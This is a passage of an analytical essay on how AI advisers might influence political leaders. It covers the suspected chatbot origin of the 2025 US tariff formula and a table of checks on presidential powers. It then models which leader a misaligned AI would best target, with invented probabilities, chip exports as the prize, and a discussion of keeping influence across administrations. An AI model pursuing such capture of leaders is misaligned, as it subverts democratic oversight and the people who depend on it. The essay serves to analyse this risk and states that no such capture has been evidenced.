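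AlgorithmWatch's largest suspected case of a chatbot influencing policy is Trump's tariffs of April 2025. For many countries, the tariff rate was half the American trade deficit with the country divided by American imports from it. If the United States bought goods worth $100 billion from a country and sold it goods worth $40 billion, the deficit was 60 per cent of imports and the tariff was 30 per cent. Observers noticed that several chatbots suggested much the same formula when asked for an easy way to balance trade. AlgorithmWatch admits that nobody can prove a chatbot was the source, and an economist working quickly could have thought of such a simple formula. If a chatbot was the source, its suggestion affected American trade with most countries before the Supreme Court ruled on the tariffs.

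### Could a large democracy be more exposed than a dictatorship?

The answer depends on the decision, because an American president can make some alone and needs other people's consent for others.

| Decision | Who could stop an American president | When |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering a nuclear strike | Nobody has a legal veto, though officers could refuse an unlawful order | Within minutes |
| Allowing exports of advanced chips | Congress, by changing the law | Usually afterwards |
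| Imposing tariffs | Courts or Congress | More than ten months later in the 2025 case |
| Spending more than Congress has approved | Congress and courts | Beforehand, if he obeys the law |

Chip exports may matter most to a misaligned AI. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to China if the United States received a quarter of the revenue. Congress did not vote on this. An adviser who could influence such decisions would not need to control the rest of the government.

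Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an AI has a 20 per cent chance of steering a minor dictator and a 5 per cent chance of steering an American president. On a decision that either can take alone, the president is the better target if his state controls more than four times as much of what the AI wants. If a court reverses his decision so quickly that the AI keeps only a tenth of the benefit, the threshold rises to forty times. The United States probably has more than forty times the computing power of Eritrea or North Korea. China is different because it has a great deal of computing power and Xi faces fewer checks than an American president.

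Presidents also leave office, so an adviser who depends on one president's trust has to win over the next. Choi lost her influence when Park lost power. An AI might keep its influence if the next president's staff continued to use the same system. The other checks would also help less if legislators and judges had come to rely on it.

A personalising democracy with great resources could therefore be more exposed than most established dictatorships, at least for decisions that its leader can make alone and that are hard to undo. This is a judgement about what capture would yield. There is no evidence that an AI has captured any elected leader.
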